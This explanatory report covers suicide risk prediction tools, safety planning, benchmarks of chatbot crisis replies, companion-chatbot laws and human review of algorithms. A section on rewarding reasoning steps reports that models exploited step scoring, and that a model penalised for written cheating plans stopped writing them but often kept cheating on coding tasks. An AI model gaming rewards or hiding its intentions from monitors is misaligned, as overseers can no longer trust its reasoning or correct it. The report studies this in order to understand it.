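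Spittal and colleagues also say that machine learning is no better than the older risk scales, but their case for this is weaker. *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) found that the odds of suicide were 4.8 times as high in patients whom earlier methods had classed as high-risk. A sensitivity of 45 percent and a specificity of 95 percent correspond to an odds ratio of about 16. Part of that gap must come from differences in who was studied, since many of the machine-learning studies covered general populations, in which people are easier to rank. Even so, the gap hardly supports a claim of no improvement. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* cites another meta-analysis that found machine learning significantly better than earlier methods.

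The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

### How low a PPV is too low?

The best-known defence of these tools rests on *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), a study of 20 million visits by nearly 3 million patients in seven American health systems. The visits were to mental health clinics or, for patients with a mental health diagnosis, to primary care. For each visit, a model estimated the patient's suicide risk over the next 90 days from up to five years of records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, past attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire.

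The 5 percent of mental health visits with the highest risk scores came before 43 percent of the suicide attempts and 48 percent of the suicide deaths. The depression questionnaire alone, which asks how often the patient has thoughts of death or self-harm, predicted them less well. The 6 percent of patients who gave either of the two most worrying answers accounted for only about a third of attempts and deaths.

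Of the patients in the top 5 percent, 5.4 percent attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26 percent died. Simon and colleagues admit that a positive predictive value of 5.4 percent would be inadequate for a diagnostic test, but they argue that doctors accept similar or lower values from tools that predict strokes and heart disease, often over many years instead of 90 days. The health systems in the study already asked for a full risk assessment after a worrying answer on the depression questionnaire, which implies a risk of only 2 to 3 percent. It would be odd to act on that answer and ignore a score that implies a risk of more than 5 percent.

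Whether a PPV is high enough depends on what the hospital will do with the flag. Let b be the value of some extra care to a patient who would otherwise attempt suicide, and c its cost to each patient who gets it, counting harm and inconvenience as well as money. Giving it to flagged patients is worthwhile if:

PPV × b > c

With a positive predictive value of 5 percent, the benefit of intervening for a person who would have attempted suicide has to be more than 20 times the burden on each person flagged. A friendly phone call may well meet that standard, but compulsory admission to a psychiatric ward probably doesn't, because 95 of every 100 people admitted would lose their freedom even though they weren't about to attempt suicide.

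The psychiatric researcher Ronald Kessler is a prominent defender of using predictions in this way. In 2021, he and colleagues led by Ross estimated how accurate a tool would have to be to justify its costs among American primary care patients. Spittal and colleagues report that in this simulation, at a specificity of 95 percent, follow-up contact was worth the money if the tool's sensitivity was at least 17 percent, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36 percent. The average cohort result in Spittal and colleagues' own review meets both thresholds, or comes very close.

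Spittal and colleagues answer that a tool with a sensitivity below 50 percent misses most of the people who will harm themselves, many of whom could have benefited from the care. That is true, but sensitivity depends heavily on the cut-off. When a study reported several cut-offs, the reviewers used the one that flags the top 5 percent. Simon and colleagues' figures for mental health visits show the results at other cut-offs. The last two columns assume, for illustration, that the extra care prevents a fifth of the attempts.

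| Flagged, per 10,000 visits | Followed by an attempt | Attempts prevented | Patients given care per attempt prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (top 5%) | 27 | 5 | 93 |
| 2,500 (top 25%) | 50 | 10 | 250 |
| 10,000 (everyone) | 63 | 13 | 800 |

The numbers are approximate, partly because one attempt can follow several visits. They show that the two sides are arguing about whether to prevent the most attempts overall, which means care for everyone, or the most per patient treated, which means care for the top 5 percent. Spittal and colleagues complain that expensive services would go largely to "the wrong people", but an even larger share would go to them if everybody received the services.

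The two sides also have different patients in mind. Spittal and colleagues mainly recommend assessing and helping everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, without sorting them by risk. About 16 percent of these patients will do so again within a year, and the whole group is small enough that a hospital can reasonably aim to help all of them. Simon and colleagues are concerned with millions of outpatients, of whom well under 1 percent will attempt suicide in the next 90 days. No health system can offer therapy to all of them, so a person or a tool has to choose who gets it.

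On this evidence, Spittal and colleagues are right that a low score shouldn't be a reason to refuse anyone help and that a high score can't justify drastic treatment. But they haven't shown that using scores to offer more people something cheap and safe is a mistake. Defenders of the scores still need to show that acting on them prevents attempts, because accurate predictions alone can't establish that.

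### A baseline for newer AI

An actuarial tool also gives developers a baseline that a newer AI should at least be able to beat, even if they never intend to use the tool on patients. Suppose a company announces that its language model predicts suicide attempts with an AUC of 0.80. That is well above most figures for clinicians, but below the 0.85 that Simon and colleagues got in 2018 with a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The two results come from different patients, so a fair comparison would require running both models on the same patients.

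The developer would fix the tool's weights and the number of patients to flag, then have the tool and the AI score the same patients at the same moment. Once the outcomes were known, the developer would count the attempts each had flagged and, as Aseltine and colleagues did, those only one had flagged. If the AI caught nothing the tool missed, there would be little reason to pay for the AI.

A fixed tool also helps explain changes in an AI's performance over time. If the AI's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.77 in a year, the latest update may have made it worse, or the new patients may be harder to rank. If the tool's AUC fell by the same amount, the patients are the more likely explanation, because the tool hasn't changed.

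Outsiders can inspect a simple tool in a way they can't inspect a large language model. Simon and colleagues published their code and every weight in their final models, so a hospital or regulator could recalculate a patient's score and see which facts had raised it. A persuasive patient or a differently worded note would change the score only by changing one of the recorded facts.

Chatbot companies can't use this baseline directly because they don't have their users' medical records. They could build a short rule that assigns points for things users say, such as mentioning a past attempt, but they would need data on users' outcomes to test whether it worked.

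### Where the tools fail

A tool that works in one health system may not work in another. Simon and colleagues warn that their model could overestimate risk where suicide attempts are less common and underestimate it where they are more common, and could rank patients less well where doctors diagnose and treat people differently. The patients in their study had insurance and medical care from the same organisation, so the records were unusually complete. A city hospital whose patients also go to three other hospitals would have only part of each person's history.

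Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, tested one method in five American health systems with more than 3.7 million patients, training a separate model in each system. Success with this approach shows that a hospital can use the same method to train a model on its own data, but doesn't show that it can use a model trained at another hospital.

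Tools can also become less accurate over time, even if they don't change. In Simon and colleagues' data, only about 15 percent of visits had answers to the depression questionnaire, and the model could treat a missing answer as information. That may have made sense when doctors mostly gave the questionnaire to patients they were worried about. If a clinic starts giving it to everybody, a missing answer will mean something else, and the old weights will be wrong. Successful prevention can have a similar effect by weakening the link between a risk factor and later suicide attempts.

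The study couldn't have detected this kind of drift, because Simon and colleagues tested their model on a random 35 percent of visits from the same health systems and years as the training data. Many of those visits must have been by patients whose other visits were used for training. A developer who uses an old tool as a baseline should therefore refit it on recent data from time to time. Otherwise a mediocre AI could beat the baseline just because the baseline is out of date.

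Overall accuracy can also hide a group for whom the tool hardly works. Suppose one group accounts for four fifths of all attempts, and a tool finds 50 percent of the attempts in that group but only 15 percent in the other. Its overall sensitivity is 43 percent, the same as in the study by Simon and colleagues, and that figure alone doesn't show the gap between the groups.

Aseltine and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their algorithm because they were concerned about bias. This prevents the algorithm from using race directly, but doesn't ensure that it is equally accurate for every group. The young people it flagged had a median of three hospital visits and 11 diagnoses on record, compared with two visits and eight diagnoses for those flagged by screening. An algorithm that depends on a long medical history will tend to miss people who have had little access to care, and access differs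 between racial groups. Checking for this problem requires measuring accuracy separately for each group, which takes a lot of data. The study included 69 Black patients who attempted suicide, so a sensitivity of 50 percent among them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Some errors in the records affect both the tool and the test of its accuracy. A doctor treating an unexplained injury may be more likely to record it as self-harm if the patient has a history of depression. The tool also gives that patient a high score because of that history, so if the injury was accidental, the tool appears more accurate than it is. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that missed attempts among low-scoring patients would have the same effect.

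Health systems also don't routinely record that someone has lost a job, a partner or a parent, though Simon and colleagues think such facts would certainly improve prediction. Between a third and a half of the people who attempt suicide or die by it have had no recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, so a tool that scores only mental health patients leaves them out.

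## Standards for what the AI must do

A process standard is a requirement about what staff or an AI must do in a case, which a reviewer can check without knowing how the case turned out or whether anyone predicted it. For example, a hospital can require staff to phone certain patients within 48 hours of assessing them for self-harm, and a manager can check the call log a week later to see whether they did. Similarly, a developer who never learns what happened to a chatbot's users can still read the transcripts and check what the chatbot did.

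### From predicting suicide to planning for safety

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told clinicians to stop using risk scales and ratings of low, medium or high risk, either to predict suicide and self-harm or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. NICE told them to assess each patient's needs instead. In April 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice to all mental health practitioners and asked services to remove risk ratings from their record systems.

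Under the new approach, the clinician and the patient work out together what puts the patient in danger and what keeps them safe. They deal with any immediate danger and then write a safety plan. NHS England's example plan, which Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed, has six parts. In the first five, the patient lists the warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping alone, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, and professionals and crisis lines to contact. The sixth covers making the patient's surroundings safer.

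NHS England's main argument against ratings is that four out of five mental health patients who die by suicide were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This is a good reason not to reserve help for patients with a high rating, but it doesn't prove that the ratings contain no information. The low-risk group may account for most deaths just because it is much larger, as it did among the 10,000 discharged patients.

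Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE reviewed very little evidence on risk tools and drew firmer conclusions than that evidence supported. NICE also had few good studies of what to do instead of using these tools, so its committee relied mostly on its members' experience for the details of the needs assessment. The case for the new approach therefore depends largely on whether safety plans and follow-up are effective.

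Clinicians still have to predict which patients will need help soonest. NICE asks for aftercare within 48 hours only for patients with ongoing safety concerns, because services can't reach everyone that fast, and a clinician has to judge who those patients are.

### Evidence for safety plans and follow-up

Only about a third of people get outpatient treatment after a suicide attempt, so researchers have looked for help that is quick to give. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* pooled 23 randomised trials of such help and found that it lowered the odds of another attempt by 28 percent. If 20 of every 100 people would otherwise make another attempt, about 15 would with the help. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be between 5 and 46 percent.

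The best-known study of safety plans covered 1,640 emergency patients at five hospitals for American veterans. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, patients who got a plan and follow-up calls were about 45 percent less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour over six months than patients who got the usual care. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes it as a randomised trial. The same article cites a randomised trial across eight emergency departments, in which screening all adult patients and making more safety plans reduced suicides and suicide-related visits by 43 percent.

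*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial of people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to. Half of them wrote a safety plan with a clinician, who then tried to phone them at least four times after their release. The researchers followed 655 people for a year and counted suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, and related hospital stays. The people with plans averaged 1.82 of these events per year, 42 percent fewer than the 3.11 among the others.

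However, 45 percent of the people with plans and 47 percent of the others had no events at all. The difference came largely from people in repeated crisis, since 3.5 percent of the first group and 8.6 percent of the second had ten or more events. The programme seems to have prevented repeated crises more than first ones. The researchers could confirm only three deaths as suicides, so the trial can't show whether the programme saves lives.

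It also can't show which part of the programme worked. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety plans seem to work better with phone calls or other follow-up than alone. In a 2022 letter, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, the psychiatrist Allan House called Nuij and colleagues "too sanguine" for concluding from six pooled studies that the plans reduce suicidal behaviour. A hospital that adopted the plan as its standard but dropped the calls might therefore lose much of the benefit while its records showed full compliance.

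The evidence justifies asking hospitals to provide both. It applies much less to chatbots, because in these studies a clinician wrote the plan with the patient and then stayed in touch. Even for safety plans on a phone app, *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* describes the evidence of effectiveness as limited.

### A checklist for a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter and adds that there probably isn't much point, since they won't be around. A developer could check the chatbot's reply against a list like this one:

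| The chatbot must | What a reviewer looks for | Can the transcript settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the distress | A response to the remark as well as to the request | Partly |
| Ask directly | A plain question about thoughts of suicide | Yes |
| Give no harmful information | Nothing that would help the user hurt themselves | Mostly, though an ordinary fact can be dangerous in context |
| Offer a crisis line | A correct number for the user's country | Yes, if the reviewer knows the country |
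| Point to other people | A suggestion to contact someone the user trusts | Yes |
| Stay engaged | Relevant replies after it has given the number | Partly |

NHS England advises that talking openly about suicide doesn't plant the idea and often brings relief. It also warns that direct questions are never enough on their own, and that patients find it impersonal when a clinician works through a checklist in front of them. Clinicians may still use a list as a private reminder. A chatbot should use its checklist the same way, so that a reviewer can find every item in the transcript but the conversation doesn't feel impersonal to the user.

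None of these items shows whether the user phoned the crisis line, or whether calling it helped.

### DistressBench

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a much larger version of such a checklist. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of its 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 requirements, which the clinicians weighted by importance. An AI drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted items and added 1,731 more.

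The researchers ran 25 models through every conversation three times. Three AI judges then decided whether the final reply met each requirement, and the majority verdict counted. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted requirements, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Replies that the clinicians had edited scored 98.7 percent, though the clinicians had the requirements in front of them as they edited.

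| Type of requirement | Agreement between clinicians | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Gives nothing harmful | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| Shows compassion | 80% | 85% | 97% |
| Recognises the distress | 75% | 83% | 93% |
| Gives the right resources | 90% | 70% | 87% |
| Helps the user calm down | 81% | 46% | 75% |
| States that it isn't a professional | 93% | 8% | 85% |

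The models did best at avoiding bad behaviour and worst at taking useful action. The clinicians agreed most on requirements that a reviewer can check by looking for particular words, such as a phone number. Their agreement on disclaimers means less, because hardly any reply had one. They agreed least on whether a reply had recognised the distress. Some apparently wanted the chatbot to name it, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it, and the instructions didn't specify which was right.

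The most widely reported result is that models missed at least one requirement about resources in 35.3 percent of the conversations in which they met every requirement for recognising the crisis. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which makes the result sound worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed requirement and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77 percent. The model offered no such route in the other 5.5 percent, which works out at about 2 percent of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis.

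Most of the misses were therefore replies that gave incomplete or generic advice. Some depend on the scoring rule, which counts only the final reply. In about a fifth of the longer conversations with a miss, the chatbot had suggested a source of help earlier and didn't repeat it in the final reply.

DistressBench also found a failure that a test for harmful content would have counted as a success. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5 percent of its attempts. The rate was 34 percent for conversations in which the user became more and more agitated, but under 1 percent for those about planning a suicide. The blanks probably came from a filter that reacted to agitation more than to danger. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, so people using the ordinary Claude app may not encounter it.

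### Other tests of chatbots in 2026

Other researchers have also found that chatbots now handle obvious crises fairly well but miss less obvious ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious. But most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing when they should have noticed the user's distress.

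Fifty licensed clinicians designed the suicide test in mPACT, a benchmark from the startup Mpathic. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the test consists of 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, and that the models handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. GeekWire adds that leading models generally avoided harmful replies but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic sells safety testing to AI companies, so it has an interest in finding problems, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a peer-reviewed study. All the models they tested handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic responses.

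Most items on any checklist apply only once the chatbot has noticed that something is wrong, so missing an indirect sign is a serious problem. A chatbot that treats a request for a farewell note as an ordinary writing task won't ask about suicide or offer a crisis line. DistressBench's clinicians also agreed less about recognition than about any other requirement, so most of the other items depend on the least reliable one.

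### Crisis protocols in law

Some of these requirements are now law for companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, Moen (2026) counted two state laws that required a crisis protocol as of October 2026.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish a description of the protocol. People harmed by a violation can sue.

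From July 2027, California will also require an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret. The detector in the earlier PPV example would trigger about 11,300 referrals per million users, most of them mistaken. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of users not in crisis, instead of 1 percent, it would trigger about 21,300 without reaching anyone else in crisis. A regulator who took a high number as a sign of diligence would favour the worse detector.

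Both laws mainly require a referral, presumably because it is easy to define and check. An operator could comply by showing every distressed user the same banner. In DistressBench, most replies that missed a resource requirement would probably have satisfied such a rule, since they did point the user towards human help.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. They can reward it for a correct final answer or for each correct step. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is nonsense. It would also turn 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce this method, which developers could avoid by rewarding correct steps instead.

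In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on school mathematics problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed less labelling. But feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, was necessary to make the reasoning sound. With it, 3.4 percent of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14 percent in the best earlier work.

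In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a model that scored solutions to harder problems. When the model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek listed step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Its researchers struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and models learned to exploit the system that scored the steps. The researchers got much better results by rewarding correct final answers.

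In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalising a model whenever its written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning, but often went on cheating.

People can label steps in mathematics because the rules determine whether each step is valid. Rein and colleagues tried something similar for crisis conversations by asking three clinicians whether each of 492 chatbot replies was safe and whether they would send it. The clinicians agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, with kappas of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, so the researchers dropped these ratings from their main results. The same clinicians agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.64, when they checked replies against specific requirements.

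A developer could therefore reward a chatbot's replies for meeting specific requirements, but not on clinicians' general sense of whether a reply was safe. Someone would still have to decide which requirements matter. In mathematics, a developer can check whether good steps lead to correct answers, but there is no such check for crisis conversations.

### Ways to pass without helping

A model trained to meet a checklist may learn to put every possible item into every reply. DistressBench already rewards this to some extent, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a requirement. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since useful advice also adds length, but 747 words is a lot for someone in crisis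 to read.

Scale AI keeps half of the conversations private so that developers can't train on them. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from learning a general style that scores well. A developer could guard against that by limiting the length of replies, or by asking clinicians to choose between short and long replies that meet the same requirements.

An average score can also hide a serious failure. The requirements for a DistressBench conversation typically total 120 points, and the most important one can be worth 20, so a reply that missed it could still score 83 percent. The best model met every requirement in only 40 percent of conversations, and the median model did so in 2 percent. For a few requirements, such as giving no harmful information, a developer should fail any reply that misses even one.

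A reply that meets most of the requirements may still not be one a clinician would send. By each clinician's own count, the replies they would send met 67 percent of the requirements, and those they wouldn't send met 58 percent. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.63. These results only weakly support the checklist, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because the clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send.

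The requirements themselves are open to dispute. The disclaimer was the item that divided the psychiatrists in Jafari's study. Nearly every DistressBench list includes one because the AI that drafted the lists was told to include it. DistressBench's clinicians mostly kept the disclaimer but gave it little weight.

The models' judgments also often differed from the standard. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had missed a requirement, next to the clinician's version, and asked which was better. The models chose the clinician's version only about a tenth of the time. When the missing item was a resource, they defended the omission in 39 percent of cases. A model's assessment of its own reply is weak clinical evidence, but the omission may sometimes be sensible, since a user who has just said that a crisis line kept them on hold for an hour may not need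 the number again.

### Does a standard need proof that it works?

Clinicians used to ask suicidal patients for a "no-suicide contract", a spoken or written promise not to attempt suicide and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning* reports that there is no evidence these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, and that they may do harm. Patients who have promised may hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. A process standard requiring these contracts would have been easy to check, but a hospital could have met it while making its patients harder to help.

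Even a good trial may not settle whether a step helps. In one early study, researchers randomly assigned 845 patients who had refused further treatment to receive either a series of brief, caring messages or none. Those who got the messages had a lower suicide rate over the next two years. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* reports that a later meta-analysis, which added five more studies, found no overall effect. The messages may help only some groups of patients.

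Still, not every item should have to wait for a trial. Nobody should run an experiment in which half of the users get harmful information, and a crisis line's number only needs to be correct. These items take little effort, and the reasons for them are strong. The case is much weaker for steps that might drive people away, such as repeating a disclaimer in every reply or ending the conversation once the chatbot has given a phone number. A developer who wants to require such steps should first show that they do more good than harm.

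Chatbot companies are in a better position than hospitals to test which suggestions lead people to seek help. Suppose 10 percent of users contact a crisis line after a generic suggestion, and a company wants to know whether a more specific suggestion raises this to 12 percent. It would need about 3,800 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 0.15 percent of users have a conversation that calls for such a suggestion each week, a service with a million users would have enough in about five weeks. Everyone in the experiment would still be directed to help.

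Contacting a crisis line doesn't necessarily make someone safer, however, so the company would need to follow users up to learn whether fewer of them attempted suicide. If 5 percent of them would otherwise make an attempt within 90 days, detecting a fall to 4.5 percent would take about 28,000 users in each group. That is far more than most hospitals could recruit, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do it if enough of them agreed to let researchers contact them later or look at their medical records.

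## What human reviewers can still contribute

Hospitals and AI companies often have a person review an AI's output, assuming the person will catch its mistakes. The reviewer of a suicide risk score or a chatbot conversation has several jobs: noticing things about the patient, making exceptions, deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, looking for faults in the system, and being accountable for what it does. Clinicians' weak record at prediction matters a lot for some of these jobs and hardly at all for others.

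### Observing the patient

A clinician who assesses suicide risk gathers many facts and then sums them up in one rating. In Kate Bentley's study of these ratings, clinicians also completed an 87-item assessment that included recent suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Nonacs reports that statistical models built on those items predicted suicide attempts much better than the ratings did.

| Setting | Patients who attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of the clinicians' overall ratings | AUC of the best models using their 87 items |
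|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

As at Barwon Health, the clinicians had recorded useful facts but hadn't combined them well. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because their ratings had only four levels and the table shows the best of several models. Those two factors probably don't explain the whole 0.16 gap in emergency departments. A hospital could therefore keep the interview and use a model to calculate the rating.

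Talking to patients also adds to what is in their medical records. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covered 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Nurses typically asked patients up to six set questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while Vanderbilt's risk model calculated a score from their records in the background. The researchers tried several ways of combining the two, including a simple rule that used the answers for patients who reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour and the model's score for everyone else.

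| Method | AUC for attempts within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using medical records | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Answers to the questions | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Simple rule combining both | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The answers predicted best over the first week and less well after that, while the model got slightly better over time. That makes sense, since the answers describe how a patient feels now and the records describe years of history.

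The main gain from combining them was fewer false alarms. At one cut-off, the answers alone identified 77 percent of the attempts within 30 days but flagged about 24 percent of all visits. The combined methods identified 78 to 80 percent and flagged about 10 percent of visits. At a stricter cut-off that flagged 5 percent of visits, the combination did barely better than the answers alone.

The order of the steps also matters, because a hospital that questions only the patients a model picks out can miss others at high risk. Many hospitals would like to work this way to save nurses' time. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, 237 were by patients whom the answers put in the highest-risk group but the model did not, and this approach would have missed all of them. Another 73 were by patients whom only the model put in that group, and more of these patients had no recorded history of suicidal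 thoughts or attempts. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) compared using the two methods side by side with using one after the other, and describe the best arrangement as still unclear.

The nurses asked set questions and recorded the answers, and did not have to predict anything. A tablet can do this too, as it did with Nock's emergency patients. But a nurse can also respond when a patient says something alarming, and that conversation may be the start of treatment.

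### Exceptions and broken legs

Meehl argued that formulas generally predict better than clinicians, but he also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but a colleague knows that he broke his leg this morning. The colleague should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will keep the professor from going and is too rare for the formula to include.

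In a hospital, a broken-leg case might be a man with no psychiatric history and a very low risk score who tells a nurse that he intends to end his life tonight. Another might be a woman whose score is high only because somebody entered another patient's suicide attempt in her records. In both cases the reviewer can name the fact and explain why it outweighs the score. A feeling that the patient "seems fine" is a much weaker reason to override the score, especially if calm patients often hide their plans.

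Unfortunately, people override algorithms much more often than they have good reason to. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released, and recommended release or detention, but the judge made the decision. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

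The study faced the selective labels problem, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look bad just for being lenient.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by choosing their exceptions at random. On average, the judges' exceptions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

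The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

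Angelova and colleagues also modeled the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the models of themselves, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The better judges beat their models, which suggests that they were using relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have.

A hospital that wanted to let only its best clinicians make exceptions would have trouble identifying them. Bail judges are easier to compare, because each hears many cases and about one in six released defendants misses court or is arrested again. If a clinician sees only six patients a year who later attempt suicide, it would take many years of results to distinguish her skill from luck.

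Human judgement did better in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Showing them the recommendations didn't make their decisions more accurate, but both the algorithm alone and a large language model would have done worse than the judges.

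The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin algorithm was harsher than the judges and would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, so their algorithm couldn't do worse than the judges by being too harsh. A tool can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its cut-off is wrong.

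People can sometimes tell when a tool has gone wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. Some of the scores they saw were incorrect, and the staff followed those less often than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation.

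Doctors had less success in a study of ear disease. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's suggestions. The clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's 499 times. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and rejected it in the other 104, where they were right only 33 times. The professors rejected it most often. With the AI's help, they got 90 percent of the main diagnoses right, compared with 94 percent for the senior residents and 95 percent for the AI alone.

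The scoring favoured the AI. The same two specialists labelled the training and test images, and the researchers dropped every image on which the two disagreed. The AI had therefore learned to label images as these specialists did, while a professor who was right when both of them were wrong would have lost a point. The clinicians also typically spent only three seconds on each image, which left them little time to find a broken leg.

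A judge can question a defendant and a nurse can question a patient, but someone who reviews chatbot conversations may see only the same transcript as the AI, and so have no extra facts about the case. Sending disputed conversations to a reviewer will help more if the reviewer can contact the user or read earlier conversations.

Some developers would like to train AI on clinicians' exceptions. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of computerized medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that each override is a valuable label because an expert has looked at a real patient and preferred a different action. But the label is still an expert's verdict. If most clinicians are like most of the bail judges, a model trained on their overrides will learn to make bad exceptions. A developer would need to check which overrides were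 right by looking at outcomes, which the paper notes can be observed.

### Agreeing with the AI too readily

Reviewers also fail in the opposite direction, by accepting mistakes they could have caught. Researchers call this automation bias, and training doesn't reliably prevent it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

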